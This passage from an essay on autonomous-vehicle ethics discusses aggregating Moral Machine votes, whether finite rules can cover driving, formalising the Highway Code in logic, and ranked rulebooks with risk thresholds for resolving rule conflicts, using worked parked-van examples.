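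Both results can be right. The 49 points do reflect some preference, because the random variation would have produced an effect near zero if visitors had ignored age. But a person can believe that AVs should treat young and old alike and still click to save the child when the site offers no neutral option. A preference that people express only because they have to choose is poor evidence for a policy.

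### Turning votes into a ruling

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of the website's comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that can rule on dilemmas nobody has voted on. They describe each outcome by 23 numbers, x. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total. Each voter gets a list of weights, β, and β · x is that voter's score for the outcome. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model gives only a probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z:

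P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap in favour of x grows. For each voter, a fitting procedure finds the weights that make that voter's actual choices most probable. The system then averages the weights over all voters. In a new dilemma, it picks the outcome with the highest average score.

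Averaging voters' weights can let one voter with a very firm preference outweigh two others. In a toy example, three voters weigh two features, the number of adults killed and the number of children killed. Anna's weights are −1 and −7, while Ben and Carl both have −1 and −1, so the averages are −1 and −3. The new dilemma is whether two adults or one child should die. The averaged model scores the adults' deaths at −2 and the child's at −3, so it selects the adults' deaths. Ben and Carl would each choose the child's death with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent, and a vote among the three individual models would favour the child's death by about 56 to 44.

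The system's published accuracy is how often the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, they agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures don't measure agreement with human answers. Noothigattu and colleagues say they couldn't test this part of the system on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would collectively choose in a new dilemma.

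In a test on simulated voters with known preferences, the fitted models found the right winner 74.6 per cent of the time, with 20 features, five options and 30 comparisons per voter. The real data have 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per voter. More voters should help, but only to the extent that the errors are random. In a simulation with ten features, doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent.

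The system does avoid having to choose between voting rules. These can disagree about who has won an election, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that all the common ones accept the top-scoring outcome of the averaged model. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other ways of defining when one option beats another, and warns that such systems must not reward people for lying about their preferences or voting several times. Anna, for example, would have won if she had exaggerated her concern for children.

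### Cases the model can't describe

Suppose this system had to choose between braking for the child beside the van and swerving towards the cyclist. It would have to represent braking as killing a girl and swerving as killing a man, since every outcome in its data is a certain death. Given the voters' preference for children, it would presumably swerve. Yet braking would reduce the impact speed to 4.3 m/s, which the child would probably survive, and the cyclist would be unharmed. The model would also give both options in the earlier choice between 10 and 13 m/s a score of zero, because neither speed kills anyone for certain.

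Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their features leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They also intend the system only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it. This restriction prevents some absurd rulings, but it also excludes nearly all driving.

Engineers could add variables for impact speed and probability, which would fix the gaps they know about. A casuist might at least notice that a person uses a wheelchair, but the model would still classify that person as an ordinary man or woman and return a high-confidence ruling with no sign that anything was missing.

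The model also assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, the assumption Kagan attacked. It penalizes a toddler as much as an adult for crossing illegally, although few people would blame them equally. Anderson and Anderson say they proved earlier that fixed weights can't capture how duties interact, and they chose GenEth's alternative clauses partly for this reason.

### More realistic cases

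If unrealistic dilemmas are part of the problem, ordinary ones may produce better judgements. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) designed six virtual-reality scenes. In one, a driver with a record of helping or harming others approaches a stop sign, stops or fails to stop, and then avoids a collision or has one. Varying the agent, the deed and the consequences gives eight versions of the scene. Cecchini and his colleagues prefer low stakes partly because dangerous situations tend to start with small bad decisions, as in the parked-van crash.

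*Morality on the road* tried this approach with written scenes. All three components affected how acceptable philosophers found the driver's conduct, and whether they leaned towards utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics made no detectable difference. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025) reports 274 participants and quotes researcher Veljko Dubljević as saying that this agreement means "we can generalize the findings".

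A larger study makes that look premature. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to rate the driver's conduct in two everyday scenes on a scale from 1 to 10. About half read the scenes and half watched them as video clips.

| What varied | Average rating, text | Average rating, video |
|---|---|---|
| Good / bad character | 5.01 / 3.95 | 5.97 / 2.25 |
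| Obeyed / broke a traffic rule | 3.79 / 5.17 | 4.94 / 3.28 |
| No collision / collision | 5.47 / 3.50 | 4.18 / 4.05 |

Ethicists who read the scenes judged drivers who broke the rule more favourably than those who followed it, while ethicists who watched the scenes did the opposite. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation. A system trained on judgements of the written scenes could learn to favour running a stop sign, while one trained on judgements of the videos could learn to stop but give almost no weight to avoiding a minor collision. Average judgements again did not differ detectably between ethicists with different philosophical leanings, but individuals within each group may still disagree a good deal.

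The driver's character had the largest effect overall, but it is the hardest factor to apply to an AV. All the drivers were human, and the scenes showed their character through acts such as abusing a child. An AV's closest equivalent is its driving style, such as how sharply it brakes or whether it lets others merge.

These results also matter for using a language model as the judge. Such a model can accept a description of a wheelchair user behind a skip without an engineer having defined a variable for either, which removes one weakness of the voting system. But a person or other software has to write the description and decide what to include. If professional ethicists reverse their verdicts when a scene moves from text to video, a model that works from text may reproduce the readers' verdicts. Its developers would then need a reason to prefer those to the viewers' verdicts, and agreement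 with a survey couldn't justify that preference.

### Would agreement justify the choice?

Because ethicists don't agree on principles, Noothigattu and colleagues propose using society's aggregated opinion instead. The best argument for this is that individual mistakes may cancel out when many people vote, but mistakes that people share won't. Moral Machine visitors were more inclined to spare executives than homeless people, and this preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Collecting more votes wouldn't remove that prejudice. Awad and colleagues themselves say that public preferences needn't be the main basis for policy, although whether people buy and tolerate AVs will depend on the rules.

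Anderson and Anderson would rely on ethicists' consensus and keep machines from making decisions where ethicists disagree. This is sensible for a system that can hand the decision to a person, but an AV 12 m from a child can't abstain, because continuing at the same speed is also a choice.

A vote also records what people chose but not why. Suppose two people choose to spare three pedestrians who are crossing legally rather than two passengers. One does so because there are more pedestrians, and the other because the pedestrians have the right of way. Their votes are identical, but they would disagree if the pedestrians were crossing against the light. If the maker tells the injured child's parents that most people would have made the same choice, the parents still don't know which reason applied to their daughter, so they can't dispute that reason.

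Popular judgement is more useful for testing a defence that somebody has already given. If nine out of ten people think 13 m/s is too fast when passing a parked van, they could all be wrong, but a manufacturer that wants to keep that speed should be able to say what they have overlooked.

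## Can a finite set of rules settle every driving situation?

A manufacturer may write its own rules for the AV instead of relying on surveys. Critics can then object that no finite set of rules can cover the infinite variety of traffic situations. This is true of a list that pairs situations with actions, since an entry for parked vans doesn't cover skips or horseboxes.

But a rule can score outcomes instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function

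r : Ξ → ℝ₊

Here Ξ is the set of possible outcomes, each a full account of how the AV and everyone around it moves. The number r(x) measures how badly outcome x violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. In one example, r(x) is the "kinetic energy transferred to human bodies".

Suppose the child behind the parked van weighs 30 kg and the much heavier AV pushes her up to its own speed. If the AV brakes and hits her at 4.3 m/s, she receives ½ × 30 × 4.3², or about 280 J. If it doesn't brake, she receives about 2,500 J. The rule therefore favours braking, and it would also favour braking for a wheelchair user behind a skip, without anyone adding a row. Censi and colleagues also don't rule out any outcome in advance, so the AV can pick the least bad option even when every option is catastrophic.

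A finite set of rules can easily give an answer in every situation, but getting the right answer is harder. A rule that minimises the distance driven also scores every outcome, and an AV that followed it would stay parked. Even the energy rule, which Censi and colleagues offer only as a simplified illustration, can give strange answers. At 4.3 m/s an 80 kg adult would receive about 740 J, so under the rule, hitting the adult counts as 2.7 times as bad as hitting the child. On an ordinary trip nearly every trajectory scores zero under this rule, so other rules are needed to choose among them. The AV also needs probabilities, because it never knows the outcome beforehand.

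### Four ways to get it wrong

Suppose the traffic lights at a junction have failed and a man in an orange jacket is waving cars through. The AV has to obey police officers and other authorised people, but he may only be a helpful passer-by. Legal philosophers discuss unclear terms like "authorised" using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) calls this the most famous hypothetical in the common law world. H. L. A. Hart introduced the example in 1958 to show that a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as roller skates.

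Rules can also conflict, such as when the AV can pass a stopped van only by crossing the solid centre line. The philosopher Ben Eggleston notes that a rule-based theory could settle conflicts with a priority rule, intuitive balancing or in some other way. Censi and colleagues rank the rules and call the result a rulebook.

Sometimes a rule needs an exception that nobody wrote. Replying to Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in the park, Lon Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet keeping it out seems silly. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for. Similarly, a temporary traffic light might stick on red for twenty minutes. It is still a red light, so an AV with no exception for broken lights will wait.

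Finally, the rules may leave out something that matters. For example, an AV might drive through a deep puddle beside a bus stop and soak the people waiting. If no rule covers spray, driving through the puddle and steering around it score the same on everything except journey time, so the AV drives through the puddle because it is faster.

An AV can detect some of these failures as they happen. Its software may give only a 55 per cent chance that the man in the orange jacket is a police officer, or find that every available trajectory breaks some rule. The stuck light and the puddle produce no such signal, because the software completes its calculation normally but gets the wrong answer.

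### The case against codification

Some philosophers think these failures would remain however carefully the rules were drafted. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require. He thinks this sensitivity doesn't consist in knowing a general principle that gives the right act once the facts are in, because no adult moral outlook works that way. However subtle a moral code was, its author would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly concluded that genuine crash dilemmas can't be standardised.

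McDowell blames resistance to this idea on a prejudice that consistent behaviour must come from a formula. He attacks the prejudice with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man who has been adding 2 correctly reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the rule, but any finite stretch of behaviour also fits other continuations. Similarly, an AV fleet that has slowed beside ten thousand vans may have learned to slow beside anything that could hide a person, or only beside tall, white, boxy vehicles, and its record so far is consistent with both.

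This is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it doesn't prove that codes must fail, because McDowell mostly appeals to what seems plausible to "an unprejudiced eye". Any planner, whether engineers wrote it or trained it, is a finite formula with an output for every input. If McDowell is right, the people who built the planner will sometimes judge its outputs to be wrong. The planner could still be wrong less often than human drivers are.

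Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view called particularism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he calls moral principles "at best crutches". According to the encyclopedia's later entry, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the most prominent argument for particularism is that reasons depend on context. A fact that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. A pedestrian's wave is usually a reason for the AV to go, but a four-year-old's wave isn't, and a wave warning that somebody has fallen in front of the car is a reason to stay put.

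Context-dependence alone doesn't rule out a finite code, because a rule can include the conditions under which a wave counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and argue that people can judge new cases well only if a finite number of considerations matter and a finite number of circumstances change their force in regular ways. Critics reply that good judgement may fail in utterly novel circumstances, so it doesn't need a complete set of principles. Richard Holton has explored a position that would be awkward for engineers, in which each moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all.

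The dispute remains open, but both sides agree that an enormous list pairing every complete description of a situation with the right verdict wouldn't be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. Such a list is possible in theory, on the common assumption that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A trained neural network might reproduce much of the list, passing vans, skips and horseboxes at sensible speeds, and still leave its maker with no reason to offer an injured child's parents.

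Dancy's remedy for bad judgement is to look more closely at the case. Defenders of principles answer that people bend their judgements in their own favour without noticing, and that a rule adopted beforehand makes this harder. For example, a company that earns more from faster trips has a motive to judge that a particular van is harmless. If it has published a speed limit for driving past vans, other people can see when it makes an exception.

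### Ignorance and undecided aims

Hart explains the gaps differently in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). If the world had a finite number of features, and legislators knew them all and every way they could combine, a rule could settle each case in advance. Legislators don't know every combination, so they haven't fully decided what they want either. When they ban vehicles from a park, they have chosen quiet over cars and buses, but they haven't decided whether quiet matters more than a child's electric toy car, which they never thought about. Hart calls the resulting uncertainty at the edges of a rule its "open texture".

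An AV maker can learn more facts from better sensors and more simulation, but it still has to choose its aims. Engineers who discover that their vehicle splashes people waiting at bus stops still have to decide how many seconds they would delay a passenger to keep those people dry.

Hart warns against freezing the meaning of a term to avoid such choices, since this settles future cases in advance "but also in the dark". Courts can leave a question open until a real case comes up, but whether an AV obeys the man in the orange jacket depends on a threshold that somebody set months earlier. Engineers can later change the threshold for the whole fleet at once, which no court can do for human drivers, but the first encounter takes place under the old threshold.

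### Broader rules and what they cost

W. D. Ross built a moral theory on the view that rules have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) attributes five basic duties to this theory: to keep promises, repair past wrongs, return favours, do good and avoid harming others. Each is a "prima facie" duty, meaning it counts for or against an act but does not alone decide whether the act is right. The right act is the one with the best balance of duties for and against it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and comes across an accident on the way should stay and treat the victims, even if that means breaking the promise.

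This deals with the missing exceptions, since nobody has to write "unless there has been an accident" into the duty to keep promises. It also makes conflict between duties a normal part of deciding. Broad duties cover some considerations that a traffic code omits, such as the minor harm of driving through a puddle and soaking a bus queue.

Ross thought that avoiding harm generally outweighs doing good, but he denied that there are general rules for comparing duties and didn't claim that his list of them was complete. John Rawls complained that a theory that leaves the weighing to intuition is "but half a conception". A thoughtful person can do this weighing as each case arises, but engineers have to specify it for an AV before the trip, as numbers or as training data.

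Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism offers a test for choosing rules. Woollard (2022) explains in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that, on this view, whether an act is wrong depends on the code of rules that would do the most expected good, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. Hooker argues that this code would contain ordinary prohibitions and a clause that overrides them when necessary to prevent disaster. An AV with such a clause could cross a solid line to save a child's life even if nobody had written an exception for that street.

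The clause covers unlisted exceptions but leaves unclear what counts as a "disaster". Hooker says the meaning varies with the rule at stake, so a much smaller disaster would justify breaking a promise than would justify seriously injuring someone. Woollard argues that the best code probably contains no exact threshold, partly because people would struggle to learn one or to see a great moral difference between n victims and n − 1. Software can easily apply an exact threshold, and the makers of an AV that compares scores will build one in somewhere, even if Woollard is right that the best moral code has none.

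The effort of learning rules can also determine which code is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* compares a simple code, which has value n once people accept it, with a more complicated one, which has value n + 5. Subtracting 1 for the effort of instilling the simple code and 7 for the complicated one makes the simple code better, by n − 1 to n − 2. Engineers can copy a complicated code into every vehicle with almost no effort, which removes much of this case for simplicity. But pedestrians and cyclists also have to know what AVs will do. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker argues that people need firmer assurances against violence, theft and broken promises than they would have if everyone calculated the best outcome each time. Someone stepping onto a crossing likewise wants to know that the AV will yield, without having to guess the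 result of its calculation.

Lawmakers often use a standard such as "reasonable care" instead of a specific rule. As Hart describes it, the standard requires precautions that avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and a court may decide only afterwards what those precautions were. Reasonable care covers puddles, stuck lights and men in orange jackets without a list of exceptions, because it leaves someone else to decide what is reasonable in each case. Resolving any conflict is part of that decision. A human driver can act on the standard because she roughly shares other people's sense of what is reasonable, but an engineer has to turn it into a specific speed for passing the van. In Keeling's terms, it is a criterion of rightness without a decision procedure.

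Hart thinks specific rules work best where one fact nearly always outweighs the others, as killing does, or where people mainly need to agree on something, such as which side of the road to use. Elsewhere a legislature can set a broad standard and let a specialised body fill in the details. That seems about right for AVs, because the right speed past a parked van, unlike the side of the road, depends on too many things for a legislature to settle with one fixed rule.

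### The Highway Code as a computer program

Traffic law contains both specific rules and broad standards, and several research groups have tried to express it in formal logic. Some take a narrow area, such as safe following distances, and state it precisely enough for a computer to verify. In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner (2025) aim for broader coverage, beginning with the UK Highway Code's rules for junctions. They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software translates into the programming language Prolog.

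Rule 171 of the Code obliges drivers to halt before the line wherever a junction has both a stop sign and a solid white line. In Sartor and Wyner's version, a vehicle must stop if all of these hold:

- it is at the junction
- it sees a stop sign
- it sees a solid white line across the road
- it is not the case that there is an exception for the vehicle

Emergency vehicles are one exception. Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody could list all the others, so they add an open-ended one for any vehicle that has a justification, such as rushing a patient to hospital. If a camera records the violation, a separate program called the validator receives the camera's report, the vehicle's view of the scene and the steps of its reasoning, then decides whether to impose a penalty. Penalties reduce the vehicle's points, and having fewer points makes the vehicle less likely to break rules.

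Prolog treats "there is no exception" as true whenever it can't derive one, so a program can reach an answer even if its list of exceptions is incomplete. Holton proposed something similar for ethics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. He takes "lying is wrong" to mean that an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one.

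With the open-ended exception, the difficulty becomes deciding what counts as a justification. The sample code accepts any justification, and in Sartor and Wyner's framework a justification can be as ordinary as being short of time. The validator has to reject the bad ones afterwards, much as a court judges whether someone took reasonable care. Their proof of concept also lets a vehicle be more flexible, for instance by speeding, when it perceives no other road user. Beside the parked van, the vehicle could meet that condition until the child steps out.

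Translating the rules into code also loses some of the law. Under Rule 170, drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The sample code omits the condition that the driver is turning, so a vehicle going straight on would also have to give way to anyone waiting at the junction. It also omits Rule 171's instruction to wait for a "safe gap", the part that requires the most judgement. Because Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensors supply reliable statements, such as that the light is red, their logic doesn't cover doubt about who the man in the orange jacket is. Their approach is more useful for accountability, since it produces a readable record of which rule applied and which exception the vehicle relied on.

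### Fewer situations, or a full stop

Engineers can also simplify the problem by restricting the ODD. If the ODD excludes motorways, snow and railway crossings, they can drop the rules about them, along with any conflicts and omissions those rules would have introduced. Even one street still allows infinitely many situations, but fewer kinds of them.

Some kinds of situations will remain whatever the ODD excludes. A company can't choose streets where a stranger will never direct traffic, and an ODD that excluded parked vans would exclude most of a city. The ODD itself has unclear terms, such as "heavy rain". Rain can also get heavier during a trip, which leaves the AV outside its ODD with a passenger on board.

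The usual answer is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that an ADS enters when it can't continue safely. Formally, this completes any set of rules. Let s be the AV's situation and f(s) its action:

f(s) = the action required by the first rule whose condition s meets

f(s) = stop, if s meets no rule's condition

Every situation either meets some condition or meets none, so f always has a value. But the single instruction "always stop" is also complete in this sense. One extra line makes the rules formally complete, but it doesn't ensure that the AV stops at the right times or that stopping is safe.

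An AV can stop when in doubt only if it detects a problem. Low confidence about the orange jacket can trigger a stop, and so can a conflict that leaves no acceptable trajectory. A missing rule about puddles can't, because the AV detects nothing unusual. Engineers can make the trigger more sensitive, but then the AV will also stop in many harmless situations, such as when a man in an orange jacket is waving to a friend.

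Stopping can also be the more dangerous choice. Nobody should stop on a railway line or in a tunnel filling with smoke. Suppose an AV stops just beyond the crest of a road where traffic moves at 25 m/s, and the driver behind first sees it from 60 m away. If she takes 1.5 s to react, she travels 37.5 m before braking. Braking at 8 m/s², she needs another 39.1 m to stop, so she hits the AV at about 16 m/s. If the AV had kept going at 10 m/s towards the next lay-by, she would have needed to slow by only 15 m/s to match its speed. She would have closed only 36.6 m of the 60 m gap by then and avoided the collision.

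Even at low speed, the harm done by stopping depends on who is delayed. Hart observes that a driver sacrifices little by stopping, looking and listening, unless he is driving to hospital with a man who is bleeding to death.

The fallback therefore needs its own rules about where to stop and when to keep moving, and these can fail in the same ways as the other rules. "Safe place to stop" is vague, and a list of places to avoid could omit the exit of a fire station. Engineers can add another fallback for when no safe place exists, but eventually they have to settle on a last resort, such as braking to a halt in the lane with the hazard lights on. This will sometimes be wrong, and they can defend it only by showing that the alternatives would be wrong more often or do more harm.

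## What should the vehicle do when its rules conflict?

An AV behind a stopped van can wait, squeeze past within its lane or cross the solid line, and each option breaks a different rule. Even when the rules score every outcome, engineers have to decide which scores matter most. Censi and colleagues do this with a rulebook, which is a finite set of rules and a ranking of them that may be incomplete.

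### How a rulebook orders outcomes

The ranking is a preorder, so a rule that outranks lane keeping also outranks every rule below lane keeping. For any two rules, one may outrank the other, they may have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave them unranked relative to each other.

The ranking of rules then produces an ordering of outcomes. With r(x) as the degree to which outcome x violates rule r, x is at least as good as y if

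for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, wherever x does worse than y on one rule, it must do better on a more important rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that two familiar methods are special cases of this ordering. Giving all the rules equal rank corresponds to a weighted sum, and ranking them completely gives a lexicographic order, in which a lower rule counts only when all higher rules are tied.

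Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four ways of dealing with an obstacle in the lane. For simplicity, they score three of the rules as 0 (obeyed) or 1 (violated).

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes close, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer than a |
| c: crosses the lane line | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer than b |
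| d: crosses the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage ranks first and path length last. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, with no ranking against each other. Trajectory a is the worst because it alone stays blocked, and c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise has the same scores. Trajectory b can't be ranked against c or d because it does better on lane keeping but worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates them. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a.

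Censi and colleagues see such gaps as useful, because a regulator could set a few priorities and leave the others to manufacturers. But the AV still has to choose, so if the regulator hasn't ranked lane keeping against clearance, someone at the manufacturer must. Developers at nuTonomy, the self-driving company where the team worked, filled in missing priorities until the order was complete. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli, 2024) also describes fully ordered rulebooks as the ones engineers use in practice.

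A rulebook can always select a trajectory from a finite list, because at least one will be beaten by no other. Many optimisation programs fail when no trajectory satisfies every constraint. To avoid this, the program in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class of rules, then the next-lowest class instead, then both, and so on upwards. With three classes, it makes at most eight attempts.

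### The child and the cyclist

Suppose the AV in the parked-van example uses a rulebook that puts avoiding harm to people first, then lane keeping, progress and comfort. The rulebook measures harm as the kinetic energy transferred to a person's body. Braking in the lane transfers about 280 J to the child. Swerving into the cyclist at 13 m/s would transfer about 6,800 J to an 80 kg rider, even ignoring the rider's own speed, so the AV brakes. If the cyclist is 60 m away, swerving hurts nobody, so the AV crosses the solid line.

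The ranking handles the distant cyclist better than the maker's principle against shifting danger did. *Patronus* (2026), a planner with six ranked tiers, works similarly. It may break traffic law only to satisfy a higher tier, for example by crossing a lane marking to avoid a collision.

But the ranking played no part in the choice between the child and the cyclist, because harm to either falls under the same rule. The choice depended on the energy formula. The engineers could instead write one rule for harm to people in the AV's lane and another for harm to people outside it. If they leave these rules unranked, the rulebook doesn't determine what the AV should do when each option hurts somebody. If they rank harm outside the lane first, the AV will hit the child even if the cyclist would only have been bruised. Writing the priority down lets other people see it and object, but the company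 still needs a reason for it.

### Ranking by fault

Censi and colleagues tried a split of this kind, based on blame. They gave a test car's planner false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't avoid a crash. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. The team then made it a higher priority to avoid collisions that would be the car's own fault than to avoid any others. With this ranking, which the team says captures a formal model of blame in traffic called responsibility-sensitive safety, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

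There is a decent case for ranking by fault. People in the correct lane rely on others to stay out of it, and an AV that swerves at them makes that reliance dangerous. Ranking by fault would also give the maker a reason for protecting the cyclist.

But the ranking protects the company as well as the public. The company is most likely to pay for crashes that are the AV's fault, and in the experiment the car took a harder impact to avoid an at-fault crash. A strict ranking also ignores how much worse one outcome is than another. For example, the AV might be able to stop before hitting the child by scraping along the parked van. Damaging the van would clearly be the AV's fault, while a court might blame the child for running into the road. If the AV had only two collision rules, ranked by fault, it would hit the child to avoid damaging the van.

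The team's fuller example of a rulebook avoids this result by putting human safety at the top, so fault matters only between outcomes that are equally or almost equally harmful. Fault is also hard to score, because whether the AV is to blame for hitting the child depends partly on whether 13 m/s was a careless speed. The company has to answer that same question, and an engineer who codes the fault rule has already answered it. Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't make such choices, and want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability after public debate.

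### Adding a rule after a surprise

Companies will discover rules they should have had. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference a rulebook already gives:

- ranking two rules that were previously unranked
- merging rules of equal rank into one, for example as a weighted sum with positive weights
- adding a new rule below all the others

This lets a company start with an international rulebook and refine it for each country. The team calls adding a rule anywhere else "potentially destructive".

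Adding a rule at the bottom of the rulebook is safe but often useless, because the lowest rule in a fully ranked rulebook only breaks exact ties. At the bus stop, an AV with a spray rule ranked below journey time would still drive through the puddle, because journey time settles the choice first. To change that choice, engineers would have to put the spray rule above journey time, and the theorem doesn't cover adding a rule there.

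How much a new rule can change the vehicle's choices depends on its rank. In a lexicographic order, the vehicle chooses between two trajectories using the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. A new rule at the top could therefore reverse any choice, while a spray rule placed just above journey time could affect only choices that safety, law and lane keeping hadn't settled.

In the four-trajectory example with lane keeping ranked first, b was the best option. Suppose somebody then opens a van door into the side of a passing AV, and the engineers add a rule about leaving room for doors and rank it above lane keeping. Trajectory b violates the new rule, so the order changes from b, c, d, a to c, d, b, a. The fleet will now cross the line on streets where it used to stay in its lane, and the company has to repeat tests it had already passed. The worst surprises are likely to cause the most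 such disruption, because they call for high-priority rules.

Rule sets can also become large. NuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules, and its developers estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". *REINS* (2026) describes a planner that had 1,023 rules after deployment, all compiled by software from a language model's descriptions. The planner activates only two or three rules at a time, so it also has to retrieve the right ones.

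### How small an improvement should count?

Under a strict lexicographic order, the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose one parked van in ten thousand hides a child who steps out, and she is as likely to appear 8 m ahead as 12 m ahead. The AV transfers an average of 0.076 J to her per van at 13 m/s, 0.003 J at 10 m/s and nothing at 8 m/s. If she might also appear closer than 8 m, 6 m/s is better than 8 m/s and 4 m/s is better still, so when harm ranks above progress, the best plan is never to set off.

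Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold:

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0)

ρ(τ) measures how badly trajectory τ may violate the rule, for example by its average violation, and γ is the level the designer accepts. With γ = 0.01 J, passing the van at 8 or 10 m/s scores zero, and 10 m/s is preferred because it makes more progress. With γ = 0.1 J, 13 m/s is also acceptable. The threshold serves much the same purpose as the ratio of harm to delay in Keeling's weighted sum, and neither can be determined from driving data.

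The designer must also choose how to measure risk. In Wongpiromsarn's example, an AV is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will enter the road whatever the AV does. If the AV slows, there is a further 9 in 1,000 chance that somebody will step out because they think it is yielding. Slowing gently therefore makes a collision ten times as likely, though a little less severe.

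If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the AV should hold its speed. If not, it should brake to a stop or move over by a metre, depending on how far the designer will let it leave its lane position. If the designer considers only the worst case, and accepts an impact at 13.2 m/s but not at 15 m/s, the AV should slow gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure and threshold.

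Another method treats scores as tied when they are close. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) does this so that small measurement errors don't change a robot's decision. But this can produce circular preferences. For example, slow, medium and fast trajectories might have harm scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, with differences of up to 1 counted as ties. The medium trajectory beats the slow one because their harm is tied and it is quicker, and the fast one beats the medium one for the same reason. Yet the slow trajectory beats the fast one, because a difference of 1.6 is too large to count as a tie.

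Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *RECTOR*, break the circle by comparing every candidate with the best one available. At each level of the ranking, they keep the candidates whose score S satisfies

S ≤ S* + ε

where S* is the lowest score among the remaining candidates and ε is the tolerance. In the example, the slow and medium trajectories survive, and the medium one wins on speed. But if the planner hadn't generated the slow trajectory, the limit would rise from 1 to 1.8, and the fast one would win. The company would then have to explain why the AV's choice between two trajectories depended on a third that it wasn't going to take.

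Wongpiromsarn's fixed threshold avoids this problem. With γ = 1, the vehicle chooses the medium trajectory whether or not the slow one is available. But above the threshold the ranking is strict again, so in an unavoidable crash a difference of one joule still outweighs all lower-ranked rules.

A weighted sum needs no tolerances, but Penlington and colleagues point out that it lets gains on minor rules make up for violations of major ones, and that some lexicographic orders can't be expressed as a single score. They therefore multiply the score of rule i by λ^(N−i), where N is the number of rules and rule 0 is the most important. They then raise λ as the program runs, so the important rules gradually dominate.

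Someone chooses the value of each of these tolerances. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), for instance, describes a 25-rule rulebook in which a single "strictness multiplier" of 1.25 tightens selected thresholds.

Judging a trajectory afterwards also requires a tolerance for small differences. Xiao and colleagues fail a trajectory if their program can find any better one. An AV that hit the child at 4.3 m/s would fail if it could have slowed to 4.2 m/s. They accept that this test could fail too many trajectories and suggest a "Provisional Pass", which would lead to further investigation.

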